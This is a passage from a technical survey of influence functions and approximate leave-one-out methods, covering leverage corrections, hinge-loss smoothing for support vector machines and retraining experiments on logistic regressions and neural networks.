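The first result agrees with the average leverage, d/n, because the influence estimate is smaller than the Newton step by a fraction equal to the leverage, h. With 100 features and a million examples, the two relative errors are about 0.01 percent and 0.001 percent. In the same case, the older bound on the Newton step's error is at least about (n/d)³, or a trillion, times the true error.

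In this model, the rates for one example are the same whether it is chosen at random or as the worst case, because no example in a large Gaussian dataset is very unusual. In real data, d/n can fail to predict an example's leverage, as it does for the email with 20 unique words.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also simulated the Gaussian model with 65,536 examples and 512 features, removing random groups. The Newton step was substantially more accurate than the influence estimate, especially for large groups. The proof does not cover this simulation, because d is twice √n, but the result supports their expectation that nothing changes abruptly at the edge of the proof's range. The rescaled influence function was less accurate on these groups. Removing k random examples reduces the curvature in every direction by a fraction of about k/n, which the sum of single-example steps does not account for. Multiplying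 that sum by n/(n − k) made it nearly as accurate as the Newton step.

### When parameters and examples grow together

The relative error d/n disappears with more data only if the number of parameters grows more slowly than the number of examples. If both grow in proportion, the ratio stays fixed, and so does the error. Zou and colleagues proved this for regularized linear models with Gaussian features, including logistic regression:

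influence estimate = (1 − h) × LOO effect + a smaller error

When the number of parameters grows in proportion to n, the LOO effect on a test example shrinks roughly as 1/√n but h does not shrink, so adding data does not correct the estimate. Dividing the estimate by 1 − h corrects it and leaves an error that shrinks roughly as 1/n.

Their simulations show how this affects rankings. They fitted logistic regressions with half as many examples as parameters and scored the order of the predicted effects with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With weak weight decay, the influence estimate scored 0.88 (94 percent of pairs in the right order) and Newfluence scored about 1.00. The effective degrees of freedom they report for this case imply an average leverage of about 0.69, so by their theorem the influence estimates were typically around a third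 of the right size, an error that barely affects a rank correlation. With strong weight decay, the average leverage was under 0.05 and both methods scored 1.00.

Bellec (2026), in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II*, proved a broader result for the Newton step and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. The result allows any strongly convex penalty, even one with kinks, and the number of parameters may grow in proportion to n. Under these conditions, the mean squared difference between the Newton step's prediction for the removed example and the retrained model's prediction is of order 1/n.

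Bellec's analysis also helps explain why the ranking survives so well. The correction factor can be written as

1/(1 − h) = 1 + p(1 − p) xᵀ(S − C)⁻¹x

For Gaussian data, Bellec shows that the product xᵀ(S − C)⁻¹x is nearly the same for every example, so the factor varies mainly with p. The factor is largest when p is near 0.5 and falls close to 1 when p is near 0 or 1.

Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, studied the distribution of true leave-one-out effects in the same regime, measuring each effect by the squared distance that the parameters move. With few parameters and many examples, an example's effect depends only on the example itself. When the numbers of parameters and examples are comparable, it also depends on all the other examples, but the distribution of effects still settles to a predictable shape. Cui derived that shape and compared it with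 a simulated logistic regression with 4,000 features and 8,000 examples. The derived and simulated distributions agreed well, with most examples having small effects and a few having much larger ones.

On average, the effect was largest for examples near the decision boundary, where p is 0.5. At a given distance from the boundary, misclassified examples had more effect than correctly classified ones. Together with Bellec's result, this suggests that influence estimates tend to be furthest below the true effect for the examples with the largest effects. Such an error narrows the range of the estimates more than it changes their order.

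### Limits for non-convex models

For a neural network, Rubinstein and Hopkins' theorem still guarantees that a local minimum exists near the Newton step if their three conditions hold, but training may not find that minimum. If training ends at a different one, the Newton step can be close to the nearest minimum and still predict the measured LOO effect poorly.

The claim that the influence estimate is too short depends on every example contributing positive curvature. In a neural network, an example can contribute negative curvature. Removing it then increases the curvature of the remaining loss, and the influence estimate can be too long. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix prevents this. But if the network has ten outputs, each example can contribute curvature in up to ten directions, so the correction requires inverting a small matrix for each example instead of multiplying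 by a single factor of 1/(1 − h).

The error rates don't transfer to neural networks either. Rubinstein and Hopkins' rates require n to be much larger than d², but many networks have more parameters than training examples. Zou and colleagues allow more parameters than examples, but only in linear models with a strongly convex penalty. They describe the Newton correction as model-agnostic, and Rubinstein and Hopkins think their rates may offer some insight into deeper models, but neither group has proved this. Cui restricts the results to convex linear models and cites evidence that LOO effects are much more brittle in neural networks. Support vector machines are convex, but these theorems don't cover them either because their usual loss has a kink.

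The theorems can apply to a common use of neural networks, in which developers freeze every layer except the last and train that layer as a logistic regression. The training loss is then convex in that layer's parameters, and the leverage formula holds exactly with the frozen layers' outputs as the features x.

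## Retraining experiments on logistic regression

According to the theory for convex models, the influence estimate should be nearly exact for a logistic regression in which every training example has low leverage, and too small where leverage is high. Retraining experiments support both predictions. Koh and Liang's well-known test, which used a model with low leverage, supports the first. In later tests with more features per example, the estimates usually ranked the effects correctly but could be far too small.

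### The test on MNIST

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to sort handwritten digits into ten classes. The model had one weight per pixel for each class, and with 784 pixels that made 7,840 parameters. They fitted it to 55,000 images with a weight decay of 0.01, using L-BFGS, an optimizer suited to convex problems, so the parameters should have been very close to the true minimum.

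They then picked a test image that the model misclassified and computed the influence of every training image on its loss, using conjugate gradients for the inverse Hessian. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimates, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss "matched closely", with the points of the scatter plot near the diagonal. They gave no correlation coefficient, but the plot shows that the predictions were right in size as well as order. They reported that the pattern held for other test images.

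Low leverage helps explain the match. The average leverage in this model is at most 7,840/55,000, or 0.14, and weight decay lowers it much further. In the summed loss, weight decay adds a curvature of at least 0.01 × 55,000 = 550 in every direction. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical digit has a squared length of about 90 and adds a curvature of at most half that, 45, in any one direction. Its leverage in that direction is at most 45/(45 + 550), or about 0.08, so the predicted step is at most about 8 percent too short.

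The test covered only the 500 training images, under 1 percent of the total, for which the formula predicted the largest effects. Large overestimates would have stood out in the plot, but the test would have missed any image whose large effect the formula failed to predict.

### Random removals

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* gives the correlations that are missing from the MNIST test. For a logistic regression, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.999 and the Spearman correlation was 0.987. For a small neural network, they were 0.03 and 0.04. The plot with these figures does not identify its dataset, but the paper's logistic regressions used two medical datasets, Cancer and Diabetes, from the public UCI collection. The researchers rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, trained with L-BFGS and set weight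 decay to 0.01.

In its main experiments, the paper removes 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. This is a harder test of ranking than removing the examples with the largest estimated effects, because most randomly chosen examples have small effects, and a slight error can reverse the order of two of them.

The estimates also included damping of 0.001, which is unnecessary for logistic regression with weight decay. In the flattest directions, where all the curvature comes from weight decay, this damping raises the curvature from 0.01 to 0.011 and makes the predicted step about 9 percent too short.

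*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* also splits the difference between influence functions and retraining into five parts and measures each by how far it moves the model's outputs on the training data. For both logistic regressions, all five rounded to 0.000. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because removing one example from a large dataset may itself move the outputs by less than 0.0005.

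A similar test on Cox regression, a linear model of survival times, shows that retraining can be noisy even for a simple model. The Cox loss compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that time, so it isn't a sum of one loss per patient, and the usual formula does not apply. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) adapts the formula to such losses and compares its estimates with retraining after single removals on two medical datasets, METABRIC and SUPPORT. The Pearson correlations were 0.997 and 0.943. Two rounds of retraining with different random seeds correlated with each other at 0.997 and 0.955, so the estimate did almost as well as a second round of retraining. If every run had reached the same minimum, the two rounds would have agreed perfectly. Much of the estimate's error on SUPPORT may therefore be noise in the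 retraining.

### Single removals with high leverage

Grens, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions*, tested a linear model with 0.73 features per training example. The model predicts the spectra of planets from simulated observations by Ariel, a planned European space telescope. It passes the inputs through 5,000 fixed random functions, then fits a linear regression with weight decay on their outputs. Retraining without each of the 6,810 examples in each of their five training sets would have taken about 24 hours in total, so they removed only five examples from each set.

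The actual changes in the model's predictions correlated strongly with the estimates. Some points lay almost on the diagonal, but the rest followed a steeper line, so their actual changes were larger than predicted. Grens and colleagues attribute the larger changes to leverage, which is the only available explanation because the model is linear, its loss is quadratic and they measured predictions instead of test loss. In ordinary least squares, removing an example divides the model's error on it by exactly 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) use this identity in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* to study how much a model reveals about its training data.

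Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same kind of error for single mislabelled examples in a logistic regression. They used a frozen image-recognition network to convert photographs of trucks and automobiles into 2,048 features each, with 9,600 photographs for training. In each trial they took a random test image, gave it the wrong label, added it to the training set and trained the model. They then predicted how removing this "poisoned" example would change the model's logit for the same image. (The logit is θᵀx, which logistic regression converts into a probability.)

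The influence estimates tended to be too small. Dividing them by 1 − h, where h is the leverage, brought them much closer to the results of retraining. The logit is linear in the parameters, so the chain rule adds no error here, and the improvement comes entirely from the correction for leverage.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model gives the poisoned image's correct label a probability of p = 0.5, and the image has a leverage of 0.8. The influence estimate is that removing the image will move the logit by 1.6 towards the correct label, which raises that label's probability to 0.83. The rescaled estimate is 1.6/(1 − 0.8) = 8, which raises the probability to 0.9997. At p = 0.5, the influence estimate is always twice the leverage, so it can't exceed 2, however large the true change. Someone who searches for poisoned data by its large estimates could therefore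 overlook such an image. Rubinstein and Hopkins recommend the rescaled estimate for this purpose but don't expect it to be a secure defence against poisoning.

### Removing groups

The influence estimate for a group of examples is the sum of its members' estimates. Koh and colleagues tested these sums on logistic regressions for five datasets, including MNIST, the Enron emails and the hospital records. For most datasets they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. Some groups were random. They chose the others to make the estimate as inaccurate as possible, using examples that had similar features or gradients, or that all had a large influence on the same test example.

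The Spearman correlations between predicted and actual effects on test predictions, test loss and the loss of the removed examples ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. But the predicted effects were often badly wrong in size, and usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. For these groups, the errors from the short step and from the curvature of the test loss have opposite signs.

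Part of the high correlation comes from the range of group sizes. The largest groups had 100 times as many members as the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by including some small groups whose members had high average influence.

They also tested groups that arise naturally. One dataset contained sentences about chemicals and diseases, labelled by 28 automatic rules. The estimates correctly ranked the effects of removing each rule's examples, with a Spearman correlation of 1. In MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, the correlation for removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. That model had 600 features, three classes and 392,702 training examples. Its average leverage was therefore at most about 0.005, so low leverage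 for single examples evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking of groups.

Suppose a dataset contains ten identical copies of an example, each with a leverage of 0.09. Removing one copy has little effect on the curvature because the other nine remain, and the Newton step is only 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.1, times the influence estimate. Removing all ten takes away 90 percent of the curvature in their direction, and the Newton step is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the influence estimate. Rescaling each copy's influence estimate separately and adding the results still gives a factor of only about 1.1, so the rescaled estimate can fail badly on groups of near-duplicates.

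### The effect of dataset size and weight decay

Rubinstein and Hopkins repeated the group experiments with smaller groups, from 0.1 to 5 percent of the training data, and with models that differ widely in the number of features per example. The features are word counts for Enron and the outputs of frozen neural networks for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Features | Examples | Features per example |
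|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | positive and negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |
| Truck vs Automobile | photographs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Cat vs Dog | photographs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| ESC-50 | natural and artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Enron | spam and legitimate emails | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| DogFish | photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |

They used IMDB to study the effect of dataset size and compared the methods on the other five datasets. The influence estimate was typically too small on all five, while the rescaled estimate was usually close to the result of retraining, though less accurate on ESC-50. On DogFish the groups contained between about 2 and 90 images, so the smallest removals were close to leaving out a single example.

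One experiment varied the number of features per example by training on random subsets of the IMDB reviews, and measured the change in loss on data that included the removed reviews. With many more reviews than features, the influence estimate and the rescaled estimate were similar. As the number of reviews fell, the influence estimate became less accurate. The rescaled estimate lost much less accuracy, though it was imperfect on some subsets. Because the features and the task stayed the same, this experiment is better evidence than a comparison between datasets that the ratio of features to examples affects accuracy.

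When a dataset has more features than examples, as DogFish does, a logistic regression can usually separate the two classes perfectly. Without weight decay, its loss then has no minimum, because larger weights always fit the data better. The strength of the weight decay therefore matters a great deal. Rubinstein and Hopkins varied it and found that the influence estimate was accurate only with strong weight decay, while the rescaled estimate was accurate at every strength they tested. Koh and colleagues had similarly found that Spearman correlations generally rose with weight decay on DogFish and three other datasets.

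Strong weight decay can make influence estimates more accurate, but it also changes the model, so neither group of researchers could choose it for that reason alone. Koh and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best accuracy on held-out data, and DogFish required the strongest weight decay of all their datasets. Rubinstein and Hopkins used the same value in their main comparison, and the influence estimates were still too small.

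### When the order is wrong

Koh and colleagues could not explain why influence functions preserved the order of the effects despite such large errors in their size. Rubinstein and Hopkins's explanation, which fits Bellec's analysis, is that the correction factor 1/(1 − h) is similar for most examples. The predicted order can be wrong when the factor varies widely between examples or groups.

Koh and colleagues showed with artificial data that influence estimates can fail when pairs of points are removed. They trained a logistic regression on 120 points with 60 features. For a pair, unlike a single example, the influence estimate and the Newton step can point in different directions. They selected the 120 pairs with the largest angles between the two, then constructed a test point for which the influence and Newton predictions were nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the two predictions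 had opposite signs. They searched deliberately for this failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens.

Rubinstein and Hopkins found a failure in real data, on Cat vs Dog. The relationship between predicted and actual effects depended on how they had chosen the group, so a group with a larger influence estimate could have a smaller actual effect. Truck vs Automobile has the same numbers of features and examples as Cat vs Dog, so the ratio of features to examples does not explain the failure by itself. One possible reason is that cats and dogs are harder to tell apart. The model classified 81 percent of their test images correctly, against 93 percent for trucks and automobiles, so more of the cat and dog training images may have had probabilities near 0.5, where leverage is highest. The rescaled estimate remained accurate on the same groups.

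## Retraining experiments on support vector machines

Like logistic regression, a support vector machine has a convex training objective, and weight decay gives it a unique minimum, but its loss has a kink. Koh and Liang found that the kink makes the plain influence estimate badly inaccurate, and that smoothing the loss for the influence calculation alone restores most of the accuracy. Their evidence is one experiment on handwritten digits. Exact leave-one-out formulas for support vector machines help explain why the plain estimate fails and why smoothing helps.

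### The hinge loss and support vectors

A linear support vector machine gives an example with features x the score wᵀx, where w is the list of weights, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. With labels y of −1 or 1, the product s = y wᵀx is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss on the example is the hinge loss:

Hinge(s) = max(0, 1 − s)

The loss is zero once s reaches 1. Below 1 it rises in a straight line, so the machine penalizes correct predictions that are too close to the boundary as well as wrong ones. In Koh and Liang's experiment, training minimized the average hinge loss plus a weight-decay penalty of 0.005‖w‖². Setting the slope of this objective to zero gives

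w = a₁y₁x₁ + … + aₙyₙxₙ

The coefficient aᵢ is 100/n if the example's s is below 1, and zero if it is above 1. At s = 1, where the hinge has no single slope, aᵢ can take any value between 0 and 100/n. The examples with positive coefficients are the support vectors. Removing any other example leaves w unchanged, so its LOO effect is exactly zero.

### Why the plain estimate fails

The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The only curvature in the Hessian comes from the penalty, which contributes 0.01 in every direction, so the inverse Hessian multiplies every gradient by 100. For a support vector with s below 1, the predicted change in w is −(100/n)yx.

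This is exactly the term that the example contributes to the sum for w. The plain estimate deletes that term and leaves every other coefficient unchanged, but retraining also adjusts the coefficients of the support vectors at the kink. Those support vectors limit the change in w, because their loss rises as soon as their s falls below 1.

In an extreme case, all 200 training examples are identical, with x = 1 and y = 1. The best weight is w = 1, which puts every example at the kink with a coefficient of 0.005. Removing one example leaves w at 1, because the coefficients of the other 199 rise slightly. But if the optimizer stops just below 1, every example has a slope of −1, and the formula predicts a change of (1/200) × 100 × (−1) = −0.5, which would halve the weight.

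Koh and Liang attribute the error to the loss on the removed example. The second derivative of that loss does not indicate how close the example is to the kink, so the formula treats the loss as linear everywhere and overestimates the example's influence.

### Smoothing the hinge

Their remedy replaces the hinge with a smooth curve:

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

The curve approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. Its largest distance from the hinge is at the kink, where it equals t log 2, or about 0.0007 for t = 0.001. To find its derivatives, write q = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − s)/t)), which rises from 0 to 1 as s falls through the kink. Then

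first derivative = −q

second derivative = q(1 − q)/t

The curvature is greatest at s = 1, where q = ½ maximizes q(1 − q), and its maximum is 1/(4t). This is 250 for t = 0.001 and 2.5 for t = 0.1. The curvature falls to half its maximum about 1.8t from the kink. The area under the curvature is 1 for every t, because the slope always changes from −1 to 0.

Koh and Liang still trained the support vector machine with the true hinge loss and kept its weights. They used SmoothHinge only for the derivatives in the influence formula, and compared the formula's prediction with the change in the true hinge loss after retraining. With SmoothHinge, each of the 200 identical examples has a slope of −½ and a curvature of 250, so the predicted change in w is (1/200) × (−½)/250.01, or about −0.00001, while the true change is zero.

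The choice of t is a compromise. Suppose one of 10,000 training examples has a squared length of 50 and lies at the kink. With t = 0.001, the example adds a curvature of 250 × 50/10,000 = 1.25 in its own direction, compared with 0.01 from the penalty. The predicted movement in that direction is less than 1 percent of what the plain formula gives. With t = 0.1, the added curvature is only 0.0125, and 44 percent of the movement remains. A large t also adds curvature from examples some distance from the kink, which would not resist a small change. But if t is much smaller than the optimizer's error, support vectors that belong at the kink can lie too far from it to add any curvature.

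Smoothing can also make the influence estimate much smaller than the Newton step when the removed example is itself at the kink. In the dataset of 10,000, the example supplies 1.25 of the total curvature of 1.26 in its direction, a leverage of 0.99, so the influence estimate is less than 1 percent of the Newton step. Other examples near the kink in similar directions would lower the leverage, as they do when all 200 examples are identical. The problem doesn't arise for a support vector well below s = 1, because its smoothed curvature is almost zero.

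### The test on handwritten 1s and 7s

Koh and Liang trained the machine to separate the 1s from the 7s in MNIST and picked a random test image that it misclassified. They retrained without each of the 100 most influential training images and compared the actual changes in hinge loss on the test image with three sets of predictions:

| Loss used for the influence calculation | Agreement with retraining |
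|---|---|
| Hinge | Considerable overestimates |
| SmoothHinge, t = 0.001 | Pearson correlation 0.95 |
| SmoothHinge, t = 0.1 | Pearson correlation 0.91 |

The paper does not report a correlation for the plain hinge. With t = 0.001, the scatter plot shows that the predictions were also about the right size. The correlation drops only slightly when t is 100 times larger, which suggests that the method does not require careful tuning of t, at least on this task.

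The experiment shows that smoothing can work for a support vector machine trained on the hinge loss, kink included. But it is weak evidence of how well smoothing works in general, because it covers one dataset, one strength of weight decay and two digits that a linear model separates easily. Koh and Liang say that other test images showed a similar trend, but give no figures for them. Like their logistic regression test, this one may have missed some influential images. Here those would be support vectors at the kink, whose influence the smoothed formula can greatly underestimate.

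Koh and Liang later applied SmoothHinge with t = 0.001 to a different support vector machine, which classified photographs of dogs and fish using a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. With this kernel, the similarity of two images falls as the distance between their pixel values grows. They did not check the influence estimates for this machine by retraining. The estimates looked plausible, since training images far from the test image had almost no estimated influence, while nearby fish mostly helped the machine classify a test fish and nearby dogs mostly made it worse at doing so. But the kernel would produce much the same pattern even if the sizes of the estimates were wrong.

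They also expected the lesson to extend to neural networks with ReLU units, which have a similar kink.

### The span of support vectors

Researchers could calculate leave-one-out changes for support vector machines without a Hessian well before this experiment. *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines* (Vapnik and Chapelle, 2000) introduced the span of a support vector, which measures how far it lies from combinations of the other support vectors, and used it to bound the expected error. Earlier bounds used the diameter of the smallest sphere that contains the support vectors. The span is never larger than this diameter and can be much smaller.

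Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, turned the span into a prediction for each example. Suppose that removing a support vector x with coefficient a does not change which of the others lie at the kink and which lie below it. Then its own s falls by exactly

a × (span)²

For a machine without a constant term in its score, the span is the distance from x to the nearest weighted sum of the other support vectors at the kink. If x is such a sum, the span is zero and removing x changes nothing, because those support vectors can replace its contribution to the score. If the squared span is 2 and the coefficient is 0.4, removing the example lowers its s from 1 to 0.2, and the retrained machine still classifies it correctly. With a coefficient of 0.6, s falls to −0.2 and the retrained machine misclassifies the example.

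This formula also shows the source of error in the plain influence estimate. For a support vector with s below 1, the plain formula predicts that its own s will fall by 100/n times the squared length of x. The exact formula uses the squared span instead, which is never larger, so the plain formula never predicts too small a fall. The plain formula uses the distance from x to zero and ignores the other support vectors. The effect on a different test example depends on directions as well as lengths, so the plain formula may not overestimate it.

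Chapelle and Vapnik acknowledge that the sets of support vectors usually change when an example is removed, but say that few examples change sets compared with the number of support vectors. They tested the rule on two tasks. In the first, they chose the width of an RBF kernel for separating the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 23 training sets of 317 images each. In the second, they chose the penalty on training errors for a breast cancer dataset, using 100 random splits into 200 training and 77 test examples. The predicted error rate was almost identical to the actual test error across the settings, and calculating the spans took about as long as training the machine.

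These results support the formula only indirectly. The error rate is the fraction of examples that the retrained machines would misclassify, so an estimate of it can be accurate even if many of the predicted changes for individual examples are somewhat wrong.

### Influence functions for kernel methods

Statisticians have studied the influence functions of support vector machines to understand robustness. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions under which the influence function of a kernel classifier exists and is bounded. If it is bounded, a tiny amount of bad data can have only a limited effect. This result does not establish how accurately the influence function predicts the effect of removing a particular example.

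*Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) used influence functions to predict leave-one-out error, but for regression. It added higher-order terms to the influence estimate, as Jaeckel had done for a single parameter, and approximated the rest of the series with a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is analogous to leverage. On 50 noisy points from a sine curve, the result differed from the exact leave-one-out error by an average of 0.00003 across kernel widths. Without this factor, the series converged slowly for narrow kernels, which bring h close to 1.

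Debruyne and colleagues used squared error and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The Huber loss has no second derivative where the two pieces meet, but they could ignore this because its slope does not jump there and a training example almost never lands exactly on that point. They could not have done so with the hinge loss, because the jump in its slope keeps some training examples exactly at the kink.

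Christmann and Van Messem (2008) extended the theory to losses with kinks through the Bouligand influence function, which uses a kind of directional derivative that can exist where an ordinary derivative does not. Liu, Jiang and Liao (2014), in *Efficient Approximation of Cross-Validation for Kernel Methods using Bouligand Influence Function*, used it to approximate cross-validation from a single training run. But Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Cross-Validation*, wrote that this method required a differentiable loss and so could not handle the standard support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss.

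Their new method smooths the hinge, much as Koh and Liang did. It replaces the kink with a piece of a parabola between s = 1 − h and s = 1 + h, where h is now a smoothing width. The curvature is 1/(2h) there and zero elsewhere. They set h = 0.05, which gives a curvature of 10, between the peak curvatures of SmoothHinge at Koh and Liang's two values of t.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets. They chose each machine's kernel width and penalty by approximate or true cross-validation, then compared the test errors over 50 random splits. On the largest dataset, five-fold cross-validation took 45 seconds with the approximate method and 257 seconds with the true one. The difference in test error was not statistically significant on any dataset. However, the approximate method had the higher average error on eight of the nine datasets with five folds and on all nine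 with ten, so it probably chooses slightly worse settings. The differences were mostly under one percentage point.

### Letting the smoothing go to zero

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions*, removed the need to choose a smoothing width. They smoothed the loss, minimized the smoothed objective, approximated the removal of one example with a Newton step from that minimum, and then calculated the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. The limit is finite, although the curvature at the kink becomes infinite.

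Their procedure differs from Koh and Liang's in two ways that matter for support vectors at the kink. First, the Newton step excludes the removed example's own curvature, so high leverage does not shrink the prediction. Second, the procedure starts from the minimum of the smoothed objective, which recovers each example's correct coefficient. Koh and Liang instead apply SmoothHinge at the true hinge solution, which gives every example exactly at the kink the same slope of −½.

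For a linear support vector machine, the limit gives Chapelle and Vapnik's formula, in which the removed example's s falls by its coefficient times its squared span. (The printed version has the wrong sign on the weight-decay term in its expression for the coefficients at the kink, as one can check from the condition for a minimum.) The agreement makes sense because both approaches assume that the other support vectors at the kink stay there.

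Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with true leave-one-out cross-validation on simulated data, using some datasets with more examples than features and some with fewer. The estimated error of the support vector machine was close to the true value. Across the models they tested, the estimates could become less accurate when the penalty was very weak. They proved that the smoothed predictions converge to their formula, but gave only a heuristic argument that the formula is close to the result of retraining.

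The missing step is a limit on how much removing one example can change which examples lie at the kink and which lie off it. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) proves such a limit for a related problem, in which the kink is in the penalty and sets whole groups of weights to zero. Removing one example changes the set of nonzero groups by at most about √n groups, up to logarithmic factors. This helps explain how an approximation that assumes this set stays fixed can still work, but the result does not cover kinks in the loss.

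Like Chapelle and Vapnik, Liu's group and Wang's group judged their methods by total error or by the settings the methods selected. Neither group repeated Koh and Liang's comparison of predicted and actual changes for single training examples, so the evidence for the correlation of 0.95 is still the original experiment.

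## Retraining experiments on neural networks, from a small CNN to ResNet-50

Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional neural network (CNN) with a smooth loss, unlike the support vector machine, whose loss has a kink but a unique minimum. The CNN's loss could have many minima, and training stopped before reaching any of them. The influence estimates still correlated well with the changes in test loss measured by retraining. Basu and colleagues later ran similar tests on networks of increasing size, up to ResNet-50, and generally found weaker correlations in the larger ones.

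These experiments date from 2017 and 2020. Sindlinger and colleagues report that researchers increasingly question using the leave-one-out effect as a target for neural networks, partly because it depends so much on chance differences between training runs. But arguments about whether influence functions work in deep networks still usually start from the correlations found in these experiments.

### Koh and Liang's network

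A CNN classifies an image by applying small filters across it in successive layers. Koh and Liang's CNN had seven sets of convolutional layers but only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on 10 percent of the MNIST training images, about 5,500 digits. They kept the network and dataset small because they had to retrain many times. The network's units used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, so the second derivatives in the Hessian existed everywhere.

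Koh and Liang trained the network for 500,000 iterations with the Adam optimizer, using 500 images per iteration. The network still had not converged. Another 500,000 iterations, each on the full training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01 before computing the estimates with conjugate gradients.

They picked a misclassified test image and removed, one at a time, the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. After each removal they retrained for 30,000 iterations, starting from the parameters already trained on all the data (a warm start). Retraining from initial parameters (a cold start) could have ended at a different minimum, and the measured effect would then have included that difference.

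The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, so a straight line accounts for about 74% (0.86²) of the variance in the actual changes among these 100 images.

Incomplete training does less harm to a correlation than one might expect. Write θ̃ for the parameters at which training stopped, where the gradient ∇R(θ̃) is not zero. Ignoring the removed example's own curvature, a damped Newton step without z is

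−(H + λI)⁻¹∇R(θ̃) + (1/n)(H + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ̃)

The first term is the step that continues the unfinished training, and it is the same for every z. The second is the change in parameters that the influence function predicts. As Koh and Liang note, the influence function therefore differs from the Newton step only by a constant. To first order, that constant shifts every change in test loss by the same amount, so it does not change the Pearson or Spearman correlation. But it can change the sign of an individual effect. If 30,000 more iterations lower the test loss whichever image is missing, the loss can fall even when a helpful image is removed, which makes that image look harmful.

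Three features of this test favoured the influence estimates. The network had fewer than half as many parameters as training images, the test image had a high loss, and all 100 training images had unusually large estimates. Basu and colleagues later varied all three.

### Weight decay, depth and width on Iris

Basu and colleagues began with their small Iris networks, using the exact Hessian to remove solver error. Iris records four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. They trained each network on the full training set for 60,000 iterations, and after each removal they retrained for 7,500 iterations, starting from the trained weights. They measured effects on the test flower with the highest loss, and compared only the most influential 16.6 percent of the training flowers, at most 25 flowers.

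For a network with one hidden layer of five ReLU units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, some directions had no curvature, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001 to invert the Hessian. Removing weight decay also greatly widened the gap between how far the parameters moved in retraining and how far the formula predicted they would move. Networks with tanh units gave similar results, so the kink in the ReLU function does not explain the problem.

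The correlation also fell with depth, considerably so by eight layers. The predicted and actual distances that the parameters moved became less correlated too, especially beyond five layers. Much of the error therefore came from predicting how the parameters would move, before the formula's last step converts that movement into a change in test loss.

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with network depth, and Basu and colleagues partly attribute the worse estimates to this increase. In one deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the largest eigenvalue and raised the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. But more weight decay also adds curvature in the flattest directions. The error bounds for convex models depend on the smallest curvature and on how fast the curvature changes, not on the largest eigenvalue. The experiment cannot show which of these changes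 improved the estimates.

Widening a network of fixed depth from 8 to 50 units lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. With one hidden layer, this increases the number of parameters from 67 to 403, which is more than the number of flowers in the Iris dataset. Basu and colleagues conclude that over-parameterization, or having many parameters relative to the data, makes the estimates worse. However, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiments 50 times in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and found no significant effect of width or depth.

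### Very wide networks

Other retraining experiments show that leave-one-out effects can be highly predictable even in networks with far more parameters than examples. In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 to 80,000 ReLU units on 5,000 images to distinguish either handwritten 7s from 9s or photographs of cars from photographs of planes. The widest digit network had about 63 million trained weights, or more than 12,000 per image.

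In a network this wide, each weight barely moves during training, so the output is almost linear in the weights. The trained network then makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Kernel regression has an exact formula for leaving out one example. Zhang and Zhang used that formula to predict the effects of removing the 40 most influential images and compared its predictions with retraining:

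| Width | Digits: Pearson / Spearman | Photographs: Pearson / Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 / 0.934 | 0.968 / 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 / 0.953 | 0.981 / 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 / 0.957 | 0.990 / 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 / 0.973 | 0.996 / 0.961 |

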